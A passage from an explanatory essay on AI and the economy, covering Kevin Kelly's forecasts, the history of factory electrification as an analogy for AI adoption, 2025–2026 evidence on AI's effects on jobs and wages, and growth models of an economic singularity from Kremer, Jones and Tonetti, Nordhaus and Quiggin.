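Kelly's main reassurance in the memo was that "we have time". Even if AI stopped improving, he wrote, organisations and households would need five to ten years to absorb what already existed. He had found only several hundred people who had lost their jobs to AI by 2024, though that count would miss people who were never hired because AI was doing the work. In early 2026, in *The Unpredicted vs the Over-Expected*, he wrote that AI had not yet brought huge visible improvements to people's lives and that much of its best work was in back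 offices. He thought the self-driving taxi was the one AI product people really wanted more of.

In September 2026 Kelly discussed the singularity on a podcast with Nils Gilman. According to *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (Gilman, 2026), Kelly thinks people can recognise a singularity only afterwards, and that language was one nobody noticed at the time. He found it silly to expect AI to bring either heaven or extinction and nothing in between. He calls himself a "protopian", someone who expects slow, uneven improvement that keeps creating new problems.

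Later that month he made much more dramatic forecasts in a talk in China, which Sina's *凯文·凯利：未来五年，99%的AI可能不会直接面对人类* (2026) reported. He expected each person to deal with one or two chief assistants, which would direct hundreds or thousands of hidden agents that would buy, sell and negotiate with one another. The table shows what a judge would have to settle before grading the forecasts.

| Forecast | Due | What a judge would have to settle |
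|---|---|---|
| 99% of AIs never deal with a person | 2031 | Does a helper program that runs for ten seconds count as an AI? |
| More money flows through agents than through the human economy | 2031 | Does the same money count each time it changes hands? |
| AI doctors are part of most people's daily lives | 2028 | Does asking a chatbot about a rash count? |
| Always-on personal agents appear, perhaps in smart glasses | 2029 | Is one product on sale enough? |
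| Exoskeletons are common | 2031 | How many people must wear one? |

Kelly's forecast about money is compatible with his view that adoption is slow, because it could come true with little change in the real economy. If a $100 order passes through five agents that each pay the next, $500 has flowed through agents, but the customer still has $100 worth of goods. Kelly also said that some heavy users of AI had become 20 to 30 percent more productive but were working longer hours.

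### Could cognification be wrong?

In its broadest form, Kelly's claim about cognification is almost impossible to refute. He calls such trends inevitable, but in Smithsonian Magazine's *Wired Founder Kevin Kelly On the Technologies That Will Dominate Our Future* he explained that he meant only their direction. A raindrop falling into a valley will go down, though nobody can predict its path. By the same reasoning, telephones were inevitable but the iPhone was not. Neither the failure of a cognified product nor slow adoption would therefore disprove the claim. Nobody can check his 2009 prediction that AI would be hundreds of times more disruptive than electrification, because it has no unit for measuring disruption.

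Some of Kelly's narrower predictions have failed. In 2014 he predicted that by 2024 Google's main product would be AI instead of search. Search advertising was still Google's largest source of revenue in 2024, though Kelly could fairly reply that search itself had come to depend on AI.

Two of Kelly's statements give approximate dates by which cognification can be judged. In 2016 he expected to see the transformation "in the next 20 years", so by about 2036. He also estimated that organisations would need five to ten years to absorb existing AI, which means they should have fully adopted the AI of 2024 by the end of 2034. If AI is very cheap by then but most farms, clinics and factories still run their equipment without it, he will have been wrong about how many processes a little intelligence improves. It would also count against him if firms added AI to their products and customers switched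 it off or refused to pay for it.

New proofs in mathematics and higher benchmark scores measure how capable the best AI is, not how widely people use it, so they are not evidence for or against cognification. A fair test would compare similar products with and without AI. For example, a manufacturer could add AI to 500 of 1,000 pumps, chosen at random, and compare electricity use, breakdowns and total cost after two years. If pumps, ovens, delivery vans and hospital beds mostly did no better with AI once its cost was included, the central claim of cognification would be false.

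## Does AI spread through the economy as electricity did?

Kelly compares AI with electricity to show how widely he expects AI to spread. But about forty years passed between the first power stations and the decade when American factories got most of the benefit. If AI spreads at that pace, most of its economic effects are still decades away. That would count against rapid cognification but not against an intelligence explosion.

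### General-purpose technologies

Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology. In *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995) defined such technologies by three traits: many industries use them, they have a lot of room to improve, and improving them makes research in those industries more productive. The electric motor, for example, saved some fuel, but it also let engineers design a better kind of factory.

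There is a good case that AI has all three traits. AlphaFold, for instance, made biology research more productive. But calling a technology general-purpose doesn't establish how fast it will spread or how much it will add to output. Economists also use the label freely. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, note that the proposed examples include lasers, the internet and mass production, and suspect that history hasn't been long enough for so many revolutions.

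### Why factories took forty years

Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford University, made the comparison with electricity famous in a 1990 article, "The Dynamo and the Computer". His comparison starts in 1900, according to Pethokoukis (2023) in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. At that time, about twenty years after Edison's light bulb, only 3 percent of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power for factory machinery.

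Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, describes how factories worked before electricity. A single steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the power to the machines. Every shaft turned all day, however few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if that meant carrying the work back and forth between machines.

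Factories switched to electricity in three stages:

1. **Line shaft drive:** a large electric motor replaced the steam engine, and everything else stayed the same. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, the motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one of them drove 1,200 looms.
2. **Group drive:** several smaller motors each turned a short shaft for a group of machines.
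3. **Unit drive:** each machine had its own motor, and the shafts disappeared.

With unit drive, factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so owners could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order the work required. They could also change one department without shutting down the rest.

The table combines Devine's output figures (1879 = 100) with adoption shares from Devine, from David and Wright, and from David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000).

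| Year | Share of US factory drive from electric motors | Output per hour of labour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | About 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | Just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | Nearly 80% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, the electric share rose about tenfold, but output per hour grew by only 1.2 percent a year. In the next decade it grew by 5.6 percent a year. Output per unit of capital had been falling for forty years, partly because owners who adopted group drive often added motors but kept the old shafts and belts. Output per unit of capital then rose by half in ten years.

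Owners had good reasons to wait. An old plant that still worked was seldom worth replacing, and few architects and engineers knew how to design the new kind. Electricity also stayed expensive. According to David, its real price fell by only 1.3 percent a year between 1892 and 1902, but by 10 percent a year between 1912 and 1920.

Electricity was probably not the only cause of the productivity surge in the 1920s. David and Wright found that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major groups of industries, which points to a cause common to nearly all of manufacturing. But mass immigration from Europe had just ended, and industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had a new reason to save labour just as electricity gave them a new way to do it. Evidence from individual factories could help separate the two causes, but *Gains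 from factory electrification* (2025) explains that it is scarce because the manuscript records of the US manufacturing census no longer exist.

Two countries can adopt the same technology and gain different amounts from it, as Britain and the United States did with electricity. By the end of the 1930s, British factories were about as electrified as American ones. Total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labour and capital, grew by 1.9 percent a year in British manufacturing between 1924 and 1937, up from 0.6 percent before the First World War. In American manufacturing, it grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to American high schools, which supplied workers who could easily learn new routines. A country could likewise put AI in every office and gain little if its firms and schools didn't adjust.

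### Solow's remark and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American total factor productivity grew about 1.4 percent a year between 1929 and 1966 but hardly grew between 1966 and 1989.

David answered that it was too early to be disappointed. Computers supplied only 0.56 percent of the services that businesses got from their durable equipment in 1979, 4.9 percent in 1985 and 13.8 percent in 1990, so computerisation in the late 1980s had got about as far as factory electrification had around 1900. Offices had also made the easiest change, much like putting the motor in the basement at Taftville. They gave each employee a personal computer, which produced better-looking letters and reports but seldom changed how people worked together.

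Productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s, which made David look prescient. But it faded after about a decade, whereas the high growth that began with factory electrification lasted, with interruptions, into the 1970s. David had warned that nobody could predict the path of computers from that of the dynamo, because firms and governments had yet to make the decisions that would shape it.

Official productivity statistics may also be inaccurate during such a transition. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue that a general-purpose technology requires a lot of investment that national accounts measure poorly, such as new procedures, training and reorganisation. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later.

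Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. In years 2 and 3, ten of them stop making units and redesign the work around a new technology. In year 4 those ten return to production, and all 100 workers make 1.2 units each. The table values the redesign work at ten units a year, the amount those ten workers would otherwise have made.

| Year | Units made | Redesign work | Measured productivity growth | Growth with redesign work counted |
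|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | −10% | 0% |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 120 | 0 | +33% | +20% |

On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises well above its starting point, roughly like the letter J. Even the 20 percent gain in the last column overstates the technology's contribution, because some of the extra output comes from the redesign work, which full accounts would count as capital.

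Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting such investment would put US total factor productivity 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. By that estimate, official figures understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. Most of the recent effect came from software. In 2018 they found that AI's effect was small but growing.

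The J-curve is a reasonable account of what happens when firms reorganise, but people can also use it to excuse bad results for years. A firm that wastes ten workers' time on a useless project shows the same dip as one that is building something valuable. Only the later rise distinguishes them, so anyone who uses the J-curve to defend AI should say when they expect the rise.

### AI as normal technology

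Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the case for slow spread in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They used "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can control and that its effects will take decades to unfold. They did not mean that AI is unimportant, since they counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too.

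They separate steps that forecasters often treat as one. Invention produces new methods and more capable models, which developers must then turn into reliable products. Adoption happens when people and firms start using those products. Adaptation is the slow process in which organisations, professions and laws change to make good use of them. A breakthrough speeds up invention directly but may leave the other steps almost as slow as before.

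One of their examples is a program that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. Where mistakes can kill people, buyers and regulators have good reason to go slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that benchmark scores are poor evidence of usefulness at work. Passing the bar exam, for example, doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's daily work.

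In July 2025 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, replied that AI was already spreading unusually fast, even in medicine and law, because professionals had started using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. This is a good reply about adoption but a weaker one about adaptation, because a doctor who asks a chatbot about a diagnosis still works in a hospital with the same appointments, records and rules.

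A more serious objection is that the argument treats AI as a tool. Factories had to reorganise around the motor because the motor could only turn things. If an AI system could do everything a remote employee does, a firm could give it that employee's job and change little else. The parts of the work that still needed people could remain weak links, but the firm would not first need a new building or a new generation of engineers.

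Narayanan and Kapoor largely accepted this point later. In a guide to their essay in September 2025, they stressed that "normal" did not mean predictable or mild. A joint statement that November set out the common ground between their essay and *AI 2027*. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. The remaining dispute is therefore largely about what AI will be able to do, which the history of electricity can't settle.

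### Use, productivity and jobs in 2026

The share of people who use AI is much larger than the share of work done with it. In a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, about 55 percent of working-age American adults said in August 2025 that they used generative AI, but only 5.7 percent of working hours were spent using it. The share of hours is closer to Paul David's measure of factory power, and it would put AI roughly where electric motors were in 1899. In the same month, a US Census Bureau survey found that just under 10 percent of firms used AI to produce goods or services, up from about 4 percent two years earlier. These figures predate the agents of 2026, so they are probably too low now. They also don't show whether AI made anyone more productive.

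Output per worker has risen in office work. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports figures from Gad Levanon, chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group. The figures cover a core of white-collar industries that produce more than 40 percent of US output with 20 percent of the country's workers. Employment in these industries peaked in November 2022 and had fallen by 1.9 percent by early 2026, while their output kept growing. Levanon thinks these industries have driven an economy-wide surge in productivity.

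AI is unlikely to explain the start of this trend. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so employment stopped growing before firms could have reorganised around it. The history of electricity and the J-curve both suggest a delay, or even a dip, before any gain. AI may well have contributed later, but Levanon's totals can't show how much, because they don't separate firms that use AI heavily from firms that don't.

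The largest estimate of lost jobs comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adjust to AI (summarised in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if white-collar employment had continued its 2005 to 2019 trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the shortfall came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

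The 1.5 million figure measures how far white-collar employment has fallen below its trend, not how much of that gap AI caused. If employment was on trend at the end of 2019, growth only about two thirds of a percentage point a year slower since then would produce the whole gap. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom are two other possible causes named in the report. Both would also make firms hire less without laying many people off.

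The report's figures on job advertisements are better evidence about AI because they compare industries. In industries where AI use was widespread, the entry-level share of postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while in the economy as a whole it had barely changed. The fall is small. If entry-level jobs had normally made up 20 percent of postings, they would now make up between 18.4 and 19.4 percent. Industries that use a lot of AI, such as software, also hired unusually heavily in 2021 and 2022, so the average may be too high a baseline.

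Recent graduates seem to have lost more. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that employment among new graduates in the most AI-exposed subjects initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 percent. Earnings fell partly because graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors. However, exposure measures what AI could do in a graduate's likely occupation, not what employers used it for. A slump in technology hiring unrelated to AI would hit many of the same graduates.

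In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), Sania Edlich and Torsten Slok of the asset manager Apollo tried to avoid that problem by using records of what people did with Anthropic's Claude. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, real wage growth in the occupations with the highest use fell by 6.7 percent relative to the others, but they detected no effect on employment. They concluded that firms were keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting jobs.

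The pattern of their results makes that conclusion doubtful. The fall was 24.3 percent for service workers and 10.7 percent for the lowest-paid quarter of workers, while the highest earners saw no significant change. Pay at the bottom had risen unusually fast during the post-pandemic labour shortage, so some of the later slowdown may have been a return to normal. The lack of an effect on employment is compatible with the Census Bureau's findings, because new graduates are a small part of any occupation and fewer openings for them would take years to show up in its total employment.

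The evidence that AI has reduced hiring for some junior jobs is therefore stronger than the evidence that it has caused most of the missing 1.5 million. A better test would follow similar firms that adopted AI at different times and check whether hiring fell and output per worker rose soon after each firm adopted it.

### Where the comparison fails

AI doesn't need a new network to reach its users. Power companies had to build stations and run wires to every customer, but anyone with a phone can use AI, and a new model can reach every subscriber on the day of its release. AI therefore avoids one cause of the delay in electrification, though perhaps not the main one, because many factory owners who could get electricity still kept their old plants.

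Old equipment should delay AI less than it delayed electricity, because a factory building could last fifty years and an office replaces most of its software much sooner. Contracts, professional rules and habits change slowly in an office, as do the records that departments keep in incompatible forms.

AI can also help with its own adoption, which electric motors could not. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a company's accounts, convert old records and teach employees to use the result. Engineers took decades to learn to design single-storey factories around electric motors, and AI could do some of the equivalent work itself. But it can't decide who is liable when it makes a mistake, or persuade a regulator to accept it. The delay is therefore likely to shrink most in firms where the main obstacle is technical work, and least where it is liability or regulation.

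Finally, what AI can do keeps changing. Motors became cheaper and more reliable, but a motor in 1925 did the same job as one in 1895, so an owner could design a factory around it and expect the design to last. Chatbots in 2023 mostly answered questions, but by 2026 agents were completing tasks that would take a person hours. A company that reorganised its customer service around chatbots may have to reorganise it again around agents. Some firms will wait to reorganise until the technology is more stable, which would slow adaptation even as invention speeds up. New firms have no old arrangements to replace, so they may adapt first, but it is much easier to start a software company than a hospital or a power grid.

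## What growth theory says about an economic singularity

Economists use "economic singularity" for growth that accelerates without limit in a model or, loosely, for growth many times faster than today's. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, sets the threshold at 20 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent for the world economy now. An intelligence explosion would not necessarily bring such growth, because people also want meals, houses and nursing, which take more than intelligence to provide. Such growth might not require superhuman minds, since machines that did every ordinary job as cheaply as people could be enough.

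### Growth over the very long run

Growth has sped up enormously since prehistory. The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained this with a simple loop. Every person has the same small chance of having a useful idea, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. A population twice as large therefore improves its technology at twice the percentage rate. Before modern times, better technology mostly led to more people, not richer ones. Population P therefore grows as

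P′ = cP²

where c is a constant. This is the equation X′ = gX^φ with φ = 2, which is very close to the hyperbola that von Foerster fitted.

Kremer compared this with population estimates going back a million years. They start with about 125,000 people, growing by about 0.0003 percent a year, and by the 1960s there were over three billion, growing by about 2 percent a year. Population had risen roughly 24,000-fold and its growth rate roughly 7,000-fold. The two did not rise quite in proportion, but the fit is good for such a simple model over such a long period.

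He also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. If more people have more ideas, the largest region should have pulled ahead. By 1500 Eurasia and Africa together had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas and then, a long way behind, Australia and Tasmania. Everyone on tiny Flinders Island had died out. This order fits the prediction, but five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

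The main alternative to a hyperbola is Robin Hanson's sequence of three exponential eras, in which growth became 246 times as fast when farming replaced hunting and 144 times as fast again when industry took over. An economy growing by 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years, so another jump of either size would make it double every one to two months. Hanson's growth rate stays steady until something new causes a jump, whereas growth on Kremer's curve should speed up continuously. Two earlier jumps are very little evidence about the size or date of a third.

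The early data may be too poor to choose between them. Estimates of world population collected by the US Census Bureau range from 1 to 10 million for 10,000 BC and from 5 to 20 million for 5000 BC, so population could have grown twentyfold between those dates or fallen by half. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that such figures can't distinguish a continuous acceleration from a few separate jumps. Growth has certainly accelerated over the past few centuries, but that could have been a single event, the Industrial Revolution.

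Kremer's loop stopped working in the twentieth century, when families began having fewer children as they grew richer and better technology no longer led to faster population growth. Charles Jones, the Stanford economist behind the idea equation, points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that income per person in the United States has risen steadily, by about 2 percent a year, for 150 years. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet did not raise that rate. Jones suggests that they may have kept it from falling as ideas became harder to find, and that AI might only do the same. But AI could also restart Kremer's loop, with machines in place of people. More output would pay for more machine researchers, and rising incomes wouldn't reduce their number.

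### Machines in place of workers

In the standard model of growth, output depends on technology, labour and capital, which means machines, buildings and other equipment. Doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only about 26 percent (capital usually has an exponent of about a third, and 2^(1/3) is about 1.26), because there are too few people to make full use of it. Investment alone therefore can't keep growth going.

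If machines can do every job, a shortage of workers no longer matters. Doubling the machines doubles output, so

Y = BK

where Y is output, K is capital and B is the output that each unit of capital produces in a year. Suppose people invest 20 percent of output, 5 percent of the capital wears out each year, and each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output. Capital then grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year, without any new technology. If better technology raises the 40 cents to 80, capital grows by 11 percent a year, and at $1.60 it grows by 27 percent. Steady improvement in machines produces steady growth in an economy that needs workers, but accelerating growth in one that doesn't.

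In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) modelled how much automation could speed up growth. If machines produce all goods and technology improves at a steady rate, the growth rate rises without limit, but output stays finite at every date. If machines also do the research, output can become infinite at a finite date, as long as ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

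Partial automation can also be enough. In a simplified version of their model, production and research follow

Y = A K^α L^(1 − α)

A′ = K^b A^(1 − β)

where A is technology and L is a fixed number of workers. The exponents α and b measure how much capital contributes to production and to research, and β, as in Jones's idea equation, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Better technology raises output, the extra output pays for more machines, and the machines find more ideas. Output reaches infinity in finite time if

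b > β(1 − α)

If α is 1/3 and β is 0.9, for example, b must be above 0.6. If automation in factories and offices raises α to 2/3, b only has to be above 0.3. Automating ordinary production therefore makes an explosion easier to reach, even if research stays the same.

These equations assume that capital can replace labour fairly easily. If it can't, a few tasks that only people can do will hold back the rest of the economy. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the 2019 model then allows explosive growth only if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

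### Weak links

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution. If machine work becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to human work, and firms then use 2 percent more of it relative to human work, the elasticity is 2. An input that gets cheaper takes a growing share of total costs if the elasticity is above 1 and a shrinking share if it is below 1, because in that case the extra amount firms buy doesn't make up for the lower price.

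Jones argues that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so slow tasks become weak links. His best-known example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because rubber seals had stiffened in the cold, and the quality of its other parts made no difference. Kremer named his "O-ring" theory of economic development after the same accident. Jones also notes that an economist's desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the 1970s, but economists are not 100 million times as productive because they still have to decide which hypothesis to test.

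The arithmetic is simplest when the elasticity is one half. It then works as it does for a research project in which thinking becomes instant, where the steps that can't be shortened set the limit. If tasks that account for a share s of all costs become free, output rises by a factor of

1/(1 − s)

Most of the gain from automation comes from the last few tasks. Software accounts for about 2 percent of the US economy, so free and unlimited software would raise output by about 2 percent. If half of all tasks became free, output would double, and if 90 percent did, it would rise tenfold.

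For other elasticities, Jones and Christopher Tonetti, another Stanford economist, raise the same fraction to the power σ/(1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity. The table shows how many times larger output becomes.

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
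| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

At an elasticity of 1 or more, making even one task free would make output infinite. The forecasts are therefore very sensitive to the elasticity, which economists can't measure precisely. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites a calculation from Jones's article in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and output rises by only 19 percent. That matches an elasticity of 0.2. At 0.5, output would double.

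The formula also leaves out what happens to the people whose tasks become free. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, output would rise by a factor of 1/(1 − s)² at an elasticity of one half. Free software would then add 4 percent, and automating half of all tasks would quadruple output. Programmers would need time to retrain for jobs such as nursing, so the gain would probably start near the formula's lower figure and rise as people retrained.

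Jones warns that the weak links that slow AI's benefits may also speed up its harm. In an economy where the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, a task such as processing payments might account for a tenth of all costs. Making it free would raise output by 11 percent, but if hackers shut down nine tenths of it, output would fall by 47 percent. AI could therefore do great damage with a single skill long before it had enough skills to transform growth.

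### Two simulated futures

To estimate how quickly the weak links might disappear, Jones and Tonetti first measured past automation. They had ChatGPT list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in different years. By these estimates, the automated share in American business overall rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. They call this a "heroic measurement", which is a fair description because there are no independent records to check it against.

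They found that machines improve at a given task at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers do. Growth came mainly from giving machines more tasks rather than from making them better at tasks they already did. If automation had stopped in 1950 while everything else continued to improve, the economy would have lost 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity between then and 2023.

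In the March 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti then simulated two futures with an elasticity of 0.3. In one, automation continues much as before. In the other, machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing. In both, automation produces ideas, which lead to more automation.

| | Past pace continues | Every industry like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly improvement at a task, compared with workers' | 3.6 points faster | 9.5 points faster |
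| Growth in income per person at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Almost 10% a year by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Explosive growth, more than 75 years away | Infinite income before 2060 |
| If 3% of tasks always need people | Growth eventually falls to a low rate | Growth eventually falls to a low rate |

Even the explosion is slow by the standards of people who expect a singularity. If the past pace continues, income in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be with steady growth. The paths with and without a permanent human share look the same for about 75 years, so until then economists could not tell from growth statistics which path the economy was on.

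If people always had to do 5 percent of tasks, perfect automation of the rest would multiply output by about 3.6, as much as 65 years of growth at 2 percent a year. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people got better at their remaining work. As examples of such work, Jones and Tonetti mention comforting a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten.

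The strength of the feedback in their model is a number, Φ, with a threshold at 1, like the strength of the loop in AI research. But Φ covers the whole economy, including the investment that higher output pays for. If Φ is below 1, and the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, growth in income per person settles at

Φn/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. In the simulation based on computers, Φ is about 2 and growth explodes. In the other it is 0.95, which with population growth of 1 percent a year gives a long-run growth rate of 19 percent. That is just short of Nordhaus's threshold, but the economy takes a very long time to approach it.

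Near the threshold, small changes in Φ have a large effect on long-run growth, which would be 9 percent if Φ were 0.9 and 99 percent if it were 0.99. The results also depend heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of how fast automation has gone. If it has gone only half as fast as estimated, Jones and Tonetti's rough formula for Φ gives about 0.57, which implies long-run growth of 1.3 percent, less than today's. In the January version of their paper, income in 2060 was 19 percent above the steady path instead of 13 percent. The model is useful for explaining why an explosion might be slow, but not for predicting when one would happen.

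Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on a personal blog, disputes how long people will remain the weak links. A later version of the fast simulation has growth reaching 13 percent by 2040, but the blogger expects at least 30 percent, because robots should match people at general physical work by about 2030. The elasticity between human and machine tasks would then stop mattering. This follows from Jones and Tonetti's own model, in which growth explodes once machines do everything, but the 2030 date is much less certain. The blogger also expects other weak links, such as energy, to remain.

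In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a singularity that arrives much sooner. Their model has several research sectors, where progress in one aids the others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5 percent of tasks in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent a singularity if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti base the pace of automation in their simulations on past decades, which makes it slow, so the disagreement is largely about whether the past is a good guide to that pace.

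### Nordhaus's six tests

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel prize, looked for signs that a singularity was approaching. In his model, the economy combines "information capital", such as computers and software, with labour and other ordinary inputs. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, information capital makes up a growing share of costs as it gets cheaper. The economy then depends more and more on its fastest-improving input, and growth accelerates.

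In his example, the elasticity is 1.25, the number of workers is constant and information capital improves by 10 percent a year. Growth looks fairly ordinary for decades, then becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Almost all income goes to the owners of capital, but output is so large that wages still rise quickly, by 200 percent a year in year 80.

Nordhaus first checked whether consumers were moving their spending towards goods whose prices were falling fast. Across 89 categories of American spending since 1929, they had shifted slightly away from those goods, which slowed growth in total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. He notes that shifts in consumer demand alone could not produce a singularity, because growth would only approach the rate of the fastest-improving industry. Unlimited growth has to come from production, which he examined with six tests on US data.

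| Sign of a coming singularity | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Earlier studies and recent data put it near 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | Total factor productivity, 1890–2014: growth peaked in the 1950s | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | 1948–2015: up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
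| Capital is rising ever faster relative to output | Since 1960: the ratio has fallen slowly | Negative |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | 1960–2012: up, mostly through intellectual property | Positive |
| Hidden gains from computers appear in other industries | Productivity outside information technology up to 2014: no broad acceleration | Negative |

Two of the six tests pointed toward acceleration, and Nordhaus called both weak. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital receives about 80 percent of income. Extending the trend since 2000, he calculated that capital would reach that share around 2100, give or take twenty years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80 percent of all capital. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, counts four of the six predictions as rejected, whereas Nordhaus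 himself judged three results negative and one ambiguous.

The last test addresses the common complaint that official statistics miss the benefits of digital technology. Nordhaus agreed that they miss some of these benefits, such as those from mobile phones. But if businesses were getting much better computers than the statistics recorded, the industries using them would show unexplained productivity gains. He found no broad gains of that kind.

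Jones and Tonetti, writing for a different purpose, give more recent data for two of the tests. Capital's share of income in American business rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023. At that pace it would reach 80 percent around 2120, which is later than Nordhaus's central date but in the same distant range. They also cite a 2025 estimate by the economist Alwyn Young that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.4 to 0.5, well below the level a singularity needs in Nordhaus's model.

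However, a rising capital share is weaker evidence than it looks. In a model with weak links, the share rises when machines take over new tasks and falls when they get cheaper at tasks they already do. The share can therefore rise for decades even if the elasticity is far below 1. Market power and rising house prices can also raise it.

The negative results show only that computers had not set off a singularity by about 2015, when few machines could take over a whole job. Nordhaus himself gives the example of an aeroplane, where going from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but going from one to none removes the need for pilots. An elasticity estimated from years when computers helped workers may be a poor guide to the effects of machines that replace them.

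### Spending on computation as its price falls

John Quiggin reduces the question to whether spending on computation rises or falls as computation gets cheaper. *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026) is a November 2026 repost of his 2005 review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, with a new introduction about the AI boom. Quiggin discusses the elasticity of demand, which measures how much more computation people buy when its price falls. If it is above 1, spending rises as the price drops, and computation takes up a growing share of the economy. If it is below 1, spending falls, and computation becomes a minor expense, like salt.

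The price of AI has recently fallen about a thousandfold, according to research by Mert Demirer, Andrey Fradkin and Nadav Tadelis (abstract in Taylor 2026, *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives freely available online*). Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on computation before a fall of that size.

| Elasticity of demand | Computation bought | Spending afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times as much | $3 billion |
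| 0.9 | 500 times as much | $50 billion |
| 1 | 1,000 times as much | $100 billion |
| 1.1 | 2,000 times as much | $200 billion |
| 1.5 | 32,000 times as much | $3.2 trillion |

People use far more computation in every row, but spending is four times as high with an elasticity of 1.1 as with 0.9. With an elasticity of 1.5, a second thousandfold fall in price would raise spending to $100 trillion, close to the output of the whole world. The elasticity would have to drop towards 1 well before then, because people can't spend more than they have.

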